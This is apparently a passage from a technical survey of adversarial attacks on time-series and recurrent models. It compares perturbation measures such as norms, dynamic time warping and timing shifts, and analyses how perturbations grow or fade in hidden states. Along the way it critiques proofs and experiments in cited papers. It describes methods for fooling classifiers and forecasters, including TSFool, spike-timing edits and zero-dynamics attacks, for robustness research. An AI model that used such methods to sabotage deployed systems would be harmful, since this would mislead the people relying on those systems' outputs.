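Many sequences have several channels, and a single ε makes little sense if the channels have different units. Suppose a hospital monitor records heart rate in beats per minute and body temperature in degrees Celsius. A change of 1 is trivial for the heart rate, but it can turn a normal temperature into a mild fever. Switching the thermometer to Fahrenheit would make the same ε almost twice as strict for that channel. An L2 limit has the same problem, because it adds squared beats per minute to squared degrees. The usual solution is to divide each channel by its range or standard deviation, so that ε is a fraction of the channel's normal variation.

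A value of ε is only meaningful relative to the scale of the input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) attack programs that recognise handwriting from pen movements. They clip the coordinates to the range from −1 to 1, so their ε of 0.1 is 5% of the range. If the coordinates ran from 0 to 1, the same ε would be 10%.

### Does a small norm mean an unnoticeable change?

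Wang and colleagues, whose TSFool attack appeared in the previous section, argue that people notice perturbations of time series much more easily than perturbations of images. They changed a single pixel of a photograph by 37.72%, which was hard to see, but the same relative change to one value of a plotted heartbeat produced an obvious spike.

They designed TSFool to make less conspicuous changes. It does not follow the gradient. Instead, it builds a simplified model of the recurrent network, a finite automaton that groups similar input values and similar hidden states together. The attack then has four steps:

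1. Find a series that the network misclassifies but the automaton classifies correctly.
2. Find the most similar series of the same class that the network classifies correctly.
3. Move the second series towards the first until the network is about to change its answer.
4. Add a little noise at randomly chosen steps to push it over the boundary.

The altered series lies roughly between two genuine members of the same class, so it has a good chance of looking ordinary.

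Wang and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation with what they call the domain perturbation ratio. It divides the total change by the sum, over all time steps, of the range of values that the dataset contains at that step:

ρ* = ‖η‖ / Σ_t (max_t − min_t)

They also introduce a "camouflage coefficient", which compares the altered series x′ with the average series of its original class, m_orig, and with the average series of the class that the network now assigns, m_new:

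C = (‖x′ − m_orig‖ / d_orig) / (‖x′ − m_new‖ / d_new)

Here d is the average distance between a class's members and its average series. Using d corrects for some classes being more spread out than others. A value below 1 means the altered series is still relatively closer to its original class. Wang and colleagues count an attack with a value above 1 as a failure, because the network's new answer is no longer surprising.

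They tested TSFool and nine other attacks on LSTM classifiers for ten datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. These are some of the averages:

| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation ratio | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.080 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.994 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.937 |
| TSFool, on series it selects | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.815 |
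| TSFool, on every test series | 83.93% | 10.71% | 0.779 |

(The first four rows leave out the highest and lowest dataset for each measure. Treating the last row the same way gives 85.6% success at a ratio of 10.4%.)

FGSM's large ratio reflects the chosen budget more than the method. FGSM moves every step by the full ε, so its ratio is ε divided by the average range. Wang and colleagues used the software library's default of 0.3 on all ten datasets, which gave ratios from 8.24% on the dataset with the widest ranges to 71.52% on the one with the narrowest. They tried other values of ε on one dataset and concluded that the defaults for FGSM and PGD were reasonable, though not the best. Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses gradients, but it searches for a small perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget, and its ratio is close to TSFool's. Four anomaly detectors similarly caught PGD more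 often, with recall of 49% to 71%, compared with 7% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 8% to 32% for TSFool.

The success rates are not directly comparable either, because TSFool selects which series to attack, while the other methods had to alter every test series, including those the network already misclassified. On ECG200, a two-class heartbeat dataset, the LSTM was 74.00% accurate before any attack, and three of the other attacks had a success rate of exactly 74.00%. They probably flipped every answer, which turned the 26% that were wrong into correct ones. TSFool's success rate was 94.29% on the series it selected. When Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks on TSFool's selection, FGSM's average success rate rose to 83.94%, but with a perturbation ratio of 77.20%. When they modified TSFool to attack every series, its perturbation ratio more than doubled, to about twice that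 of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Wang and colleagues also asked 65 volunteers to judge plots of altered heartbeats. For each of seven series altered by TSFool, the volunteers chose whether it fitted better with its original class or with the class the network had assigned. The original class received 57% of the votes and won on five of the seven series. In a second test, the volunteers saw two altered versions of the same heartbeat and chose the one that fitted the original class better. TSFool's version received 87% of the votes, and PGD's 10%. The second result is clear, but it compares TSFool with PGD at a large budget. Neither test measured whether a series looked tampered with.

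The coefficient relies on distance from the class average, which is a rough guide to what looks normal. If the heartbeats in a class peak at slightly different times, their average has a low, broad peak that resembles none of them.

### Why sign perturbations look jagged

A gradient-sign perturbation is either +ε or −ε at each time step, except in the rare case where the gradient is exactly zero. When the gradient changes sign between neighbouring steps, the perturbation jumps by 2ε. If the signs were random, this would happen at about half of all steps.

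In a smooth signal, such as a sine wave of amplitude 1 with 100 time steps per cycle, the value never changes by more than about 0.063 from one step to the next. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation jumps by 0.2 whenever its sign flips, about three times the wave's largest change, so the plotted line turns into a sawtooth. Time steps that hardly affect the network's output still move by the full ε, including those in flat stretches of the signal, where a jump is easiest to see. Repeating the attack with smaller updates does not necessarily make the perturbation smoother, because many values still end up at +ε or −ε.

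In a photograph, similar jumps between neighbouring pixels tend to blend into the texture. They are easier to see in a line plot, because it shows each value as a position on the page and people are good at spotting kinks in a line. Tamura and colleagues observe the same problem in handwriting, where FGSM and its variants satisfy a small norm limit but produce visibly shaky strokes that a human would be unlikely to draw.

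### Limiting the jumps

One remedy is to penalise the jumps directly. The attacker adds a smoothness term to the quantity that the attack minimises:

λ × Σ_t |η_{t+1} − η_t|

Over 100 steps, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has 99 jumps of size 0.2, which sum to 19.8. A constant shift of 0.1 has no jumps, so its sum is zero, even though the two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms. A larger λ gives smoother perturbations but makes it harder to change the network's answer. In the previous section's example with a recurrent weight of −0.5, for instance, an alternating perturbation did more damage than a constant shift of the same size.

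Another option is a hard limit on the change between neighbouring steps. With a per-step budget of 0.1 and no other limit, the perturbation can go from −0.1 to +0.1 at once. If it may change by only 0.01 per step, the same move takes 20 steps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, use a limit of this kind in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and the attacker alters what it observes. Their limit loosens as the attack proceeds:

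‖η_t − η_{t−1}‖ ≤ L_t, where L_t = L_{t−1} + α‖η_{t−1}‖

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the first limit is 0.01, α is 0.1, and the attacker always pushes as far as possible in one direction. The perturbation reaches 0.10 at the sixth step and 0.36 at the tenth, when the permitted jump is 0.099. The rule therefore prevents sudden jumps only early on, and it needs a separate cap on the total size, which Xu and colleagues also use. They chose the rule to model attackers who build up gradually, not to measure what people notice, and they use it to train more robust agents.

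### Allowing for shifts in time

All the limits so far compare the two series step by step. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because two recordings of the same event can differ in timing or speed. Scaling the values, as above, does not correct for such differences. They propose dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that first stretches and compresses the time axes to align the two series as well as possible. The algorithm fills in a table whose entry in row i and column j is the smallest total difference achievable when aligning the first i values of one series with the first j values of the other. Each entry is the difference between the i-th value of the first series and the j-th value of the second, plus the smallest of the entries above, to the left, and diagonally above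 and to the left. The last entry covers both full series and is the DTW distance.

Take the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which has one peak, and two altered versions:

| Altered series | Change | L2 distance | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | The peak comes one step earlier | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | A second peak appears | 1 | 1 |

The heartbeat with a second peak is closer to the original in L2 distance than the one that comes slightly early. Dynamic time warping (DTW) reverses this order, which better matches how most people would judge them.

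Belkhouja and colleagues also give evidence that L2 limits can be too loose. In WISDM, a dataset of movements recorded by phones, some signals from different classes are no more than 2 apart in L2 distance. FGSM and PGD needed an ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the signals. An altered signal could therefore be further from its original than a real signal of another class is, and its original label might no longer be correct. The comparison uses pairs of signals that happen to be close, so it doesn't show how common this is.

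However, DTW does not exclude jagged perturbations. Step-by-step comparison is one of the alignments available to DTW, so the DTW distance is never larger than the step-by-step distance. A sawtooth that satisfies the Euclidean limit therefore also satisfies a DTW limit of the same size. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that, for the same numerical bound, the DTW limit allows everything the Euclidean limit allows and more. They see this as an advantage because it reveals attacks that a Euclidean search would miss.

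The DTW distance is also slow to compute. Comparing two series of 1,000 steps requires a table of a million entries, and the best alignment changes at every iteration of the attack. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this by fixing one randomly chosen alignment for the whole attack. The distance along any single alignment is at least as large as the DTW distance, so keeping it below the bound keeps the DTW distance below it too. They had to exclude extreme alignments, which match a few steps of one series to very many of the other, because these produced signals that no longer resembled the original. Their attack succeeded on every input to the networks they designed it for, but these were convolutional, not recurrent.

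### Changing the timing and leaving the values alone

An attacker can also leave the values as they are and change when they occur. At each iteration, Tamura and colleagues' attack on handwriting inserts a point halfway between two neighbouring points and deletes one elsewhere, so the number of points stays the same. It deletes points that strongly support the network's current answer and inserts points where they have little effect on that answer. The pen still follows almost the same path, but it passes some parts faster and others more slowly.

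On handwritten digits, these edits reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5%. The iterated gradient-sign attack reduced it to 10.9% but distorted the characters more. Tamura and colleagues drew the characters as images and measured their similarity to the originals on a standard scale, where 1 means identical. The gradient-sign attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58, the timing edits 0.75, and Carlini and Wagner's attack 0.76. As with TSFool, an ordinary gradient attack that keeps its perturbation small did about as well as the specialised method. Tamura and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice the edits.

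Timing edits are a natural fit for spiking neural networks, which communicate through brief pulses. Each neuron adds up incoming pulses in a potential that leaks away over time, and fires when the potential crosses a threshold. It therefore carries a state from one step to the next, as a recurrent network does. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, attack such networks by moving existing pulses in time, without adding or removing any. They define three budgets that correspond to the usual norms. If the attacker moves three pulses from times 5, 20 and 40 to times 6, 20 and 37, then

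- the largest shift is 3,
- the total shift is 4, and
- the number of pulses moved is 2.

The ordinary norms would be of little use here because they don't measure how far a pulse moves in time. Moving a single pulse into an empty time slot changes two input entries by 1, whether the pulse moves one slot or fifty.

A gradient-sign step cannot move a pulse, because it changes only the value at a fixed time. Yu and colleagues give each pulse a probability for every possible shift, compute gradients for those probabilities, and convert the result into a valid set of pulse times at each iteration. On DVS-Gesture, a dataset of hand gestures filmed by a camera that records changes in brightness as timed events, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the pulses. Yu and colleagues justify their limits by the timing errors of real sensors rather than by human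 perception, which may be the better basis for the many sensor streams that people never look at.

Very small timing changes can make a network misclassify an input. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested every way of moving one input count into a neighbouring 5-millisecond slot in 100 spoken words, a total of 725,070 changes. Of the 84 words that the network initially classified correctly, 13 had at least one such change that made it wrong. Five of the 100 words accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. Average accuracy concealed this vulnerability, since it was slightly higher after a random change (84.54%) than before (84.00%). The gradient was an unreliable guide to the rarest cases. A search in order of gradient had to cover 73% of the changes to the 84 words before it found all 13 vulnerable words.

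### What listeners notice

Sound differs because people do not normally examine a recording point by point. A plot of an ECG200 heartbeat shows all 96 of its values. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) attacked six-second clips with 96,000 values each. At 16,000 values per second, jumps between neighbouring values sound like background noise.

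Gong and Poellabauer applied the gradient-sign step twice to the raw recordings, scaled to values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.02, the error rate of an LSTM-based model that distinguishes angry from sad speech rose from 16% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. They played five attacked clips to ten listeners, who judged all of them to be natural speech and correctly identified the emotion every time and the speaker's gender 98% of the time. An earlier type of attack changes acoustic features and then reconstructs the sound from them. Listeners judged only 6% of clips natural after reconstruction alone, without any attack.

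The test was small, and "natural" is an easy standard to meet. The listeners also judged every clip with an equal amount of random white noise to be natural, so they evidently accepted some noise in speech. Gong and Poellabauer describe the perturbation as sounding like normal noise, so people can hear it but have no particular reason to suspect an attack.

Listening tests give different results when the question is stricter. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes a study in which listeners compared attacked speech with the original and said whether the two were identical. They heard a difference 95% of the time, or 71% of the time when the attack hid its changes beneath louder sounds in the recording. These perturbations were designed to keep working under physical-world conditions, which makes them easier to hear.

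The numerical limits also suggest that Gong and Poellabauer's perturbation was audible. In 16-bit audio, sample values run from −32,768 to 32,767. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports that several earlier attacks on speech recognition used limits between 100 and 400 on this scale, and describes a perturbation of 500 as "fairly perceptible". If Gong and Poellabauer's range from 0 to 1 covers the full 16-bit scale, their ε of 0.02 corresponds to about 1,300. A perturbation of the same size is more noticeable in a quiet recording than in a loud one, so audio researchers often report its loudness relative to the original, in decibels.

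Loudness still only approximates what people hear. For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a much larger listening test, in which at least five volunteers rated each of 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The researchers compared the ratings with existing measures of audio similarity and concluded that they needed a new one trained on human judgements.

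## Does a perturbation fade or grow inside the hidden state?

A perturbation to one input changes the hidden state at that step, and each later step multiplies that change by a state Jacobian. If these multiplications shrink the change, little of it remains when the network produces its output. If they enlarge it, a perturbation to an early input can affect the output more than the same perturbation at the last step. The outcome depends on the recurrent weights and the current state, so the same trained network can shrink some perturbations and enlarge others.

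### One state value and no tanh

The simplest case is a network with a single state value and no squashing function:

h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t

Its final state is a weighted sum of the inputs:

h_T = x_T + w x_{T−1} + w² x_{T−2} + … + w^{T−1} x₁

The gradient with respect to an input k steps before the end is therefore w^k. If w is positive, all the gradients are positive, and a gradient-sign attacker moves every input by ε in the same direction. The final state then shifts by

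ε(1 + w + w² + … + w^{T−1}) = ε(1 − w^T)/(1 − w),

or by εT if w = 1. (If w is negative, the attacker alternates the signs, and the size of w takes its place in the formula.) With ε = 0.1, the shifts are:

| Recurrent weight | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 13,780 | 190 million |

In Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about images, the shift ε × m × n grows with the number of inputs n unless the mean absolute weight m falls too fast. Here the weights are the powers of w. For w = 0.5 they add up to 2 however long the sequence is, so going from 100 to 200 steps halves m from 0.02 to 0.01 and leaves the shift unchanged. Only w = 1 reproduces the image result. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) supports that result with experiments in which adversarial examples consistently became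 easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rose. It does not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the architecture of the networks.

The image argument still applies to values that the network reads in the same step. If each step reads n values with a mean absolute weight of m, the total shift is ε × m × n × (1 − w^T)/(1 − w). A network that reads 640 sound samples per step can be vulnerable even if its memory is short, because the shifts from those 640 samples add up within the step.

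Fading also reduces the advantage of an attack over random noise. Over 100 steps with w = 1, random signs typically shift the state by 1, and the attack shifts it by 10. With w = 0.5, random signs typically shift it by 0.115, and the attack shifts it by 0.2. The ratio is smaller because only the last few steps matter, and they are too few for random signs to cancel out.

An attacker with an L2 budget for the whole sequence can exploit the fading by perturbing the last steps most. The best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so for w = 0.5 the last step receives 75% of the squared budget, and the two steps before it receive 18.75% and 4.7%. FGSM gives each of 100 steps 1%, although the first 90 steps together produce only 0.1% of the shift. At an L2 size of 1.0, the L2 attack shifts the state by 1.15 and FGSM shifts it by 0.2. The two attacks are identical when w = 1. When w = 1.1,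 the L2 attack perturbs the beginning of the sequence most, and the first step receives 17% of the squared budget.

### How tanh limits the growth

A shift of 13,780 is impossible in a network that passes its state through tanh, because every state lies between −1 and 1, so two states can differ by at most 2. Suppose h_t = tanh(w h_{t−1} + x_t), the original inputs are all zero, and the attacker adds 0.1 at every step. With w = 1.1, the state rises for about twenty steps and settles near 0.70. With w = 0.5, it settles near 0.195, almost the same as without tanh. The ratio between the shifts in the two networks falls from about 69,000 to less than 4.

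A perturbation can still grow a lot before its growth stops. With w = 2, a first input of 0.01 and zero input afterwards, the state roughly doubles at each step until tanh slows its growth, and it reaches 0.95 at step ten. If the first input is −0.01 instead, the state reaches −0.95, and further zero inputs do not reverse the difference. Changing one input by 0.02 has therefore moved the state by 1.9, nearly its full range.

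Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this behaviour in terms of dynamical systems. A network left to run without input tends to settle into one of several attractors, which for the network here are about 0.96 and −0.96. The starting states that lead to the same attractor form its basin. A small push across the boundary between two basins causes a large and lasting change, while a push that stays inside a basin fades. For example, if the state of this network has already settled at 0.96, changing an input by 0.02 moves the state by only 0.0017, and the difference shrinks to 0.0003 one step later. The same weights can therefore amplify a perturbation or suppress it, depending on where the state is. Inputs can also hold the state near a boundary or push it across.

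For a state with many values, the recurrent weight becomes a matrix W. Pascanu and colleagues show that in a tanh network the influence of early steps must fade exponentially if the size of W is below a limit, and can grow only if it is above that limit. They state the limit as a largest eigenvalue of 1, but their proof uses the norm of W (its largest singular value), which is the most W can stretch any vector in one step. The difference matters because an attacker only needs a change to last until the network produces its output, and a matrix with small eigenvalues can still amplify a change before it fades. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet without tanh it turns a change of 0.1 in the second state value into a change of 1.0 in the first, one step later. That change is still 0.5 after four steps and falls to 0.02 after ten.

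Keeping W small has a price. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a penalty strong enough to rule out growth confines the network to a regime in which all information dies out exponentially, so it cannot retain anything for long. Useful memories and perturbations pass through the same weights. (A later section takes up stability as a defence.)

Gates make the recurrent weight depend on the input. If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.99, a stored change fades by 1% per step, and a constant change of ε in the content added at each step accumulates to about 63ε after 100 steps. An attacker can also change the gate itself. Lowering the input to the gate's sigmoid by 0.1 at every step moves the gate from 0.99 to about 0.989, so after 100 steps the cell retains 33% of its old contents instead of 37%. This loss does damage even if the perturbation itself fades completely.

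Perturbations can also grow through the layers of an image classifier. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) followed clean and attacked images through ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and found that the difference between them grew roughly exponentially, by a factor of about 747 from input to output, or an average of 1.44 per layer. An image classifier has a fixed number of layers, but an unrolled recurrent network gains one with each time step. If a perturbation grew by a factor of only 1.1 per step, it would reach the same 747-fold growth in about 70 steps.

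### Do vanishing gradients stop the attack?

Gong and Poellabauer concluded that gradient attacks on recurrent networks fail on long inputs. Their speech classifier cut each six-second recording into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds, processed each frame separately, and passed the results in order to an LSTM. When they plotted the gradient of the loss for all 96,000 samples, it was close to zero for the first 60,000, which fill about 94 of the 150 recurrent steps. They argued that the perturbation would have meaningful values only near the end of the recording, and called this an inherent problem of recurrent networks. They computed their attacks on a feed-forward substitute instead.

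Their mathematical explanation has a gap. They bound the size of the derivative of tanh(U x_t + W s_{t−1}) with respect to s_{t−1} by 1, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. But the chain rule also multiplies by W, so the correct bound is the norm of W, which can be larger than 1. Even a bound of 1 would not prove that the product of many such derivatives approaches zero, since a product of ones is still one. Pascanu and colleagues had published the condition for vanishing gradients, including the recurrent weights, six years earlier. Gradients often do vanish, but because of the particular weights and states of a trained network.

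*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) provides independent evidence that gradients vanish in LSTMs. It studied saliency, the absolute size of the input gradient, as a measure of which inputs a network relies on. The researchers trained LSTMs on synthetic sequences of 100 steps with 100 values per step. Each sequence was random noise, except for a block of values raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, so it was using the block. Yet its gradients there were tiny, and its saliency had essentially no overlap with the block (a score of 0.000, where 1 is perfect). When the block lay in the first 30 steps, accuracy was only 53.4%, so the LSTM had failed to learn the task.

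Ismail and colleagues attribute the fading to the forget gate. Their measurements do not depend on their formula, but the formula exaggerates the fading because it multiplies by the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, as well as by the forget gate. A change stored in the memory cell is multiplied only by the forget gate at each step. The output gate and tanh affect it once, when the network reads it out. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an output gate of 0.5, about 37% of a change remains in the cell after 100 steps, while multiplying by both gates at every step would leave a fraction of 3 × 10⁻³¹.

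Tiny gradients hinder FGSM less than Gong and Poellabauer suggest, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves even an input with a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ by the full ε. It fails to move an input in the right direction only if the computed gradient is exactly zero or rounding errors have given it the wrong sign.

A shrinking gradient becomes exactly zero only when it is too small for the computer to represent. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read marks on ballot papers, reports that ordinary 32-bit values keep their full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and that the smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A gradient that starts at 1 and halves at every step back would take 149 steps to reach that smallest value, almost the full length of Gong and Poellabauer's sequences. Sample 60,000 lies 56 recurrent steps before the end, so its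 gradient would have to shrink to less than a sixth of its size at each step, on average, to become exactly zero. That is possible in a network that forgets very quickly, but a plot in which the values look close to zero cannot show that they are exactly zero.

The ballot study also found gradients of exactly zero, but for a different reason. When its researchers ran PGD on a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and empty bubbles, the input gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 test images. The network's output probabilities were so extreme that they had rounded to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero at the output layer and therefore at every earlier layer. In a recurrent network with one final output, the same rounding would make the gradient zero at every time step, including the last. Gong and Poellabauer found nonzero gradients near the end, so rounded output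 probabilities do not explain their plot.

Rounding is a separate problem. Signs become unreliable when large terms nearly cancel, or when numbers fall below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, where 32-bit arithmetic starts to lose digits. Above that limit, it keeps about seven significant digits however small the number is. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces some failed attacks on image classifiers to such errors. It proposes rescaling the network's raw outputs, using the gap between the two largest, before computing the loss. For fading memory, there is an even simpler fix when the network gives one answer at the end. The attacker can rescale the backward signal δ_t to length 1 after each step, because multiplying it by a positive number changes no signs.

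Even so, correct signs for the early inputs may matter little. If the gradient for an input is 10⁻²⁰, moving that input by ε has almost no effect on the loss. In the linear network with w = 0.5, an attacker who got the first 90 of 100 signs wrong would lose about 0.2% of the shift. Here a vanishing gradient means that the network is insensitive to small changes in early inputs, and the attack is still close to the strongest possible for that ε.

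The exception is a network whose gradient is small only near the original input. Small pushes to a state deep inside a basin die out, but a somewhat larger push may carry the state over the boundary. In the experiment by Ismail and colleagues, replacing the block of raised values with lowered ones would presumably change the LSTM's answer, even though the gradient for those values was very small. In such cases a single step can miss an attack that would succeed, and repeating the step may help if the gradient grows along the way. Gong and Poellabauer did not report a direct attack on their LSTM for comparison, so their experiment cannot show which case applied.

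### A bound on the growth

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the attack as a control problem, with the perturbation as the control that steers the hidden state. They use the analysis to design an attack that needs no future inputs, which the next section describes. To simplify the mathematics, they replace the separate time steps with continuous time, so that the state changes at a rate f(h, x). If h₁ is the clean state and h₂ the attacked one, their bound has the form

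‖h₂(t) − h₁(t)‖ ≤ C × γ(t) × exp( ∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds ).

Here C is a constant, β measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, and γ adds up the size of the perturbation multiplied by the network's sensitivity to its input. The bound grows linearly with the sensitivity to the input but exponentially with the sensitivity to the state. If β is constant at 0.5 and t is 10, doubling the input sensitivity doubles the bound, while doubling β raises the exponential factor from 148 to about 22,000. Deka and colleagues conclude that the recurrent weights matter more than the input weights for how far the states diverge.

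One step in their derivation does not hold in general. They assume that if two states are far apart, the weighted sums of their values must also differ, but the differences can cancel. A standard argument applied directly to the distance between the states gives a bound of the same form, so the conclusion still holds.

The bound is also very loose, because β is a norm and can't be negative, even when the state decays. For example, in the system dh/dt = −h + x, the state decays towards the input, and a constant perturbation of size α never shifts it by more than α. But β is 1, so the bound at t = 10 is about 220,000α. The bound's exponential growth is therefore not evidence that any actual perturbation grows exponentially.

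Deka and colleagues acknowledge this looseness and turn to the matrix measure, a quantity that can be negative and so distinguishes decay from growth. With it they derive a condition under which two states, once separated, keep moving apart even if the attacker stops. For a network with the update tanh(Uh + Wx + b), the condition requires for every state value i that

cosh²(z_i) + Σ_{j≠i} |U_ij| < U_ii, where z_i = U_i h + W_i x + b_i,

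and it must hold for every state h whose values lie between −1 and 1. (The paper writes cosh² as 1/(1 − tanh²), which is the same thing.)

No tanh network can satisfy this. One permitted state has every value set to 1 or −1 so that all its contributions push z_i in the same direction as the input and bias. In that state, z_i is at least as large in size as U_ii, so cosh²(z_i) is at least cosh²(U_ii). For any number a, cosh²(a) is at least 1 + a², which is greater than a, so the left side exceeds the right. If U_ii is 2, for example, the left side is at least 14.

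Deka and colleagues' simplified test for the condition is also wrong. It requires 2‖U_i‖₁ + W_i x + b_i + 0.8 < 2U_ii, where ‖U_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in row i. A single neuron with U = 2 and a combined input and bias of −1 passes, since 3.8 is less than 4. But at h = −1, z is −3 and cosh²(z) is about 101, far above 2.

The condition can't hold everywhere because it would make the distance between states grow exponentially without limit, and tanh keeps states between −1 and 1. The theorems that rest on it therefore don't apply to tanh networks as a whole. Growth can still occur in part of the state space. For a single neuron with U = 2 and no input or bias, the inequality holds while the state lies between about −0.44 and 0.44, where growth was fastest in the earlier example with a first input of 0.01.

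### State-space forecasters

State-space models, a current class of models, use a similar linear recurrence. They update the state by h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, with matrices in place of w and no tanh inside the recurrence, and put the nonlinear functions between layers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses one such model, SpaceTime. Its encoder reads a window of past values, and its decoder forecasts one value at a time, feeding its own predictions back in.

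If the model has one encoder layer and one decoder layer and the nonlinear parts do nothing, the forecaster reduces to a single matrix that multiplies the input window. The worst error from a perturbation of L2 size 1 is then that matrix's largest singular value, and the corresponding singular vector is the best attack. The matrix's entries contain powers of A and of the decoder's matrices. If the encoder or the decoder has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) above 1, the bound on the error can grow exponentially with the length of the input window. If the decoder is unstable once its predictions feed back into it, the bound can also grow exponentially with the number of steps forecast. This is the same kind of growth as in the w = 1.1 row of the table, but here it can happen in two separate places.

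The accompanying experiment gives only weak support, because its results fit the claim that error grows with length but do not demonstrate exponential growth. Anand and Pappas trained small linear predictors on a noisy sine wave and found that error under attack rose steadily with both window length and forecast horizon. But when they varied the window length, the encoder's spectral radius stayed between 0.87 and 0.93. The encoder was therefore stable, and powers of its matrix cannot explain the increase. They do not give the decoder's radius without feedback. When they varied the horizon, the radius of the decoder with feedback was between 0.998 and 1.003. At 1.003, a perturbation grows by only about 35% over 100 steps.

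Anand and Pappas also describe how a perturbation can grow inside the state without showing in the output. Suppose an encoder outputs x_t − 1.39x_{t−1}, and the attacker adds 0.001 to the input at the first step and 1.39 times the previous change at each later step. After the first step, the attack has no effect on the output, but the change in the stored value keeps growing and passes 0.7 after twenty more steps. Control engineers call this a zero-dynamics attack. One of the encoders that Anand and Pappas trained had the weakness it needs, with the same factor of 1.39. The attack eventually exceeds any fixed per-step budget, but they consider it realistic because they limit the attacker by what an alarm would detect instead of by a norm.

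Under that kind of limit, an attacker may not need the gradient. Anand and Pappas scaled the whole input window up or down until the forecast error was just below the alarm threshold, which requires no access to the model. On a dataset of daily births in the United States, this raised the mean absolute error from 379 to 922, while their gradient attack raised it only to 380. The gradient attack was evidently ineffective there, perhaps because its steps were small, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the strongest gradient attack could do.

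*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (November 2026) tested FGSM with ε = 0.1 on two models using financial data. The attack raised the mean squared error of Mamba, a state-space model whose recurrence depends on its input, from 0.0018 to 0.0314. The error of a Transformer, which has no recurrent state, rose only from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The study did not rank the models by robustness because neither could usefully forecast returns. It also did not test whether Mamba's recurrence caused the difference.

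### Attacks that stop and start

A more direct test of persistence is to attack only some of the steps and see whether the network recovers. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018), an early example, altered only the first frames of a clip and found that the changes carried over and helped to fool the classifier on the later, clean frames.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control simulated bodies from camera images, and does so much more systematically. The agents all belong to the Dreamer family and use a world model, a recurrent network that predicts how its hidden state will change and corrects the prediction with each new image. The attacker perturbs each image within an L-infinity budget, using either one gradient-sign step or ten. One attack maximises the difference between the predicted hidden state and the one the agent infers from the image.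 The scores below are for that attack and for random noise, averaged over four agents, four tasks and budgets from 0 to 0.12. The maximum score is 1.

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| First half | 0.915 | 0.725 |
| Second half | 0.931 | 0.804 |
| Every 2nd | 0.918 | 0.784 |
| Every 4th | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Every 6th | 0.959 | 0.954 |

Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the same number of frames in the second half. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that early errors stay in the recurrent state and affect decisions after the attack has stopped. That may be part of the explanation, but the attack's effects on the simulated world also persist. An agent that falls over during the first half begins the second half on the ground, even if its hidden state is accurate by then. Replacing the hidden state at the midpoint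 with one computed from clean images could separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

The intermittent attacks suggest that errors in the hidden state fade quickly. Relative to random noise, attacking every frame lowered the agents' scores by 0.337 points, while attacking every fourth frame lowered them by 0.015. If each attacked frame did the same damage independently, attacking a quarter of the frames would have lowered scores by about 0.084. Three consecutive clean images were apparently enough to correct most of the error, though physical inertia may also have reduced the effect of a single bad action. With only one clean image between attacks, the drop was still 0.134.

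The size of the disturbance in the hidden state also predicted the damage poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared five gradient attacks across 80 combinations of agent and task. The attack that pushes the hidden state as far as possible from its clean value was the most harmful in only 4, while one that lowers the agent's estimate of how well it is doing was the most harmful in 32. A large change in the hidden state does little harm if the parts of the network that choose the action barely respond to it, and a small change can do more harm if they are sensitive to its direction.

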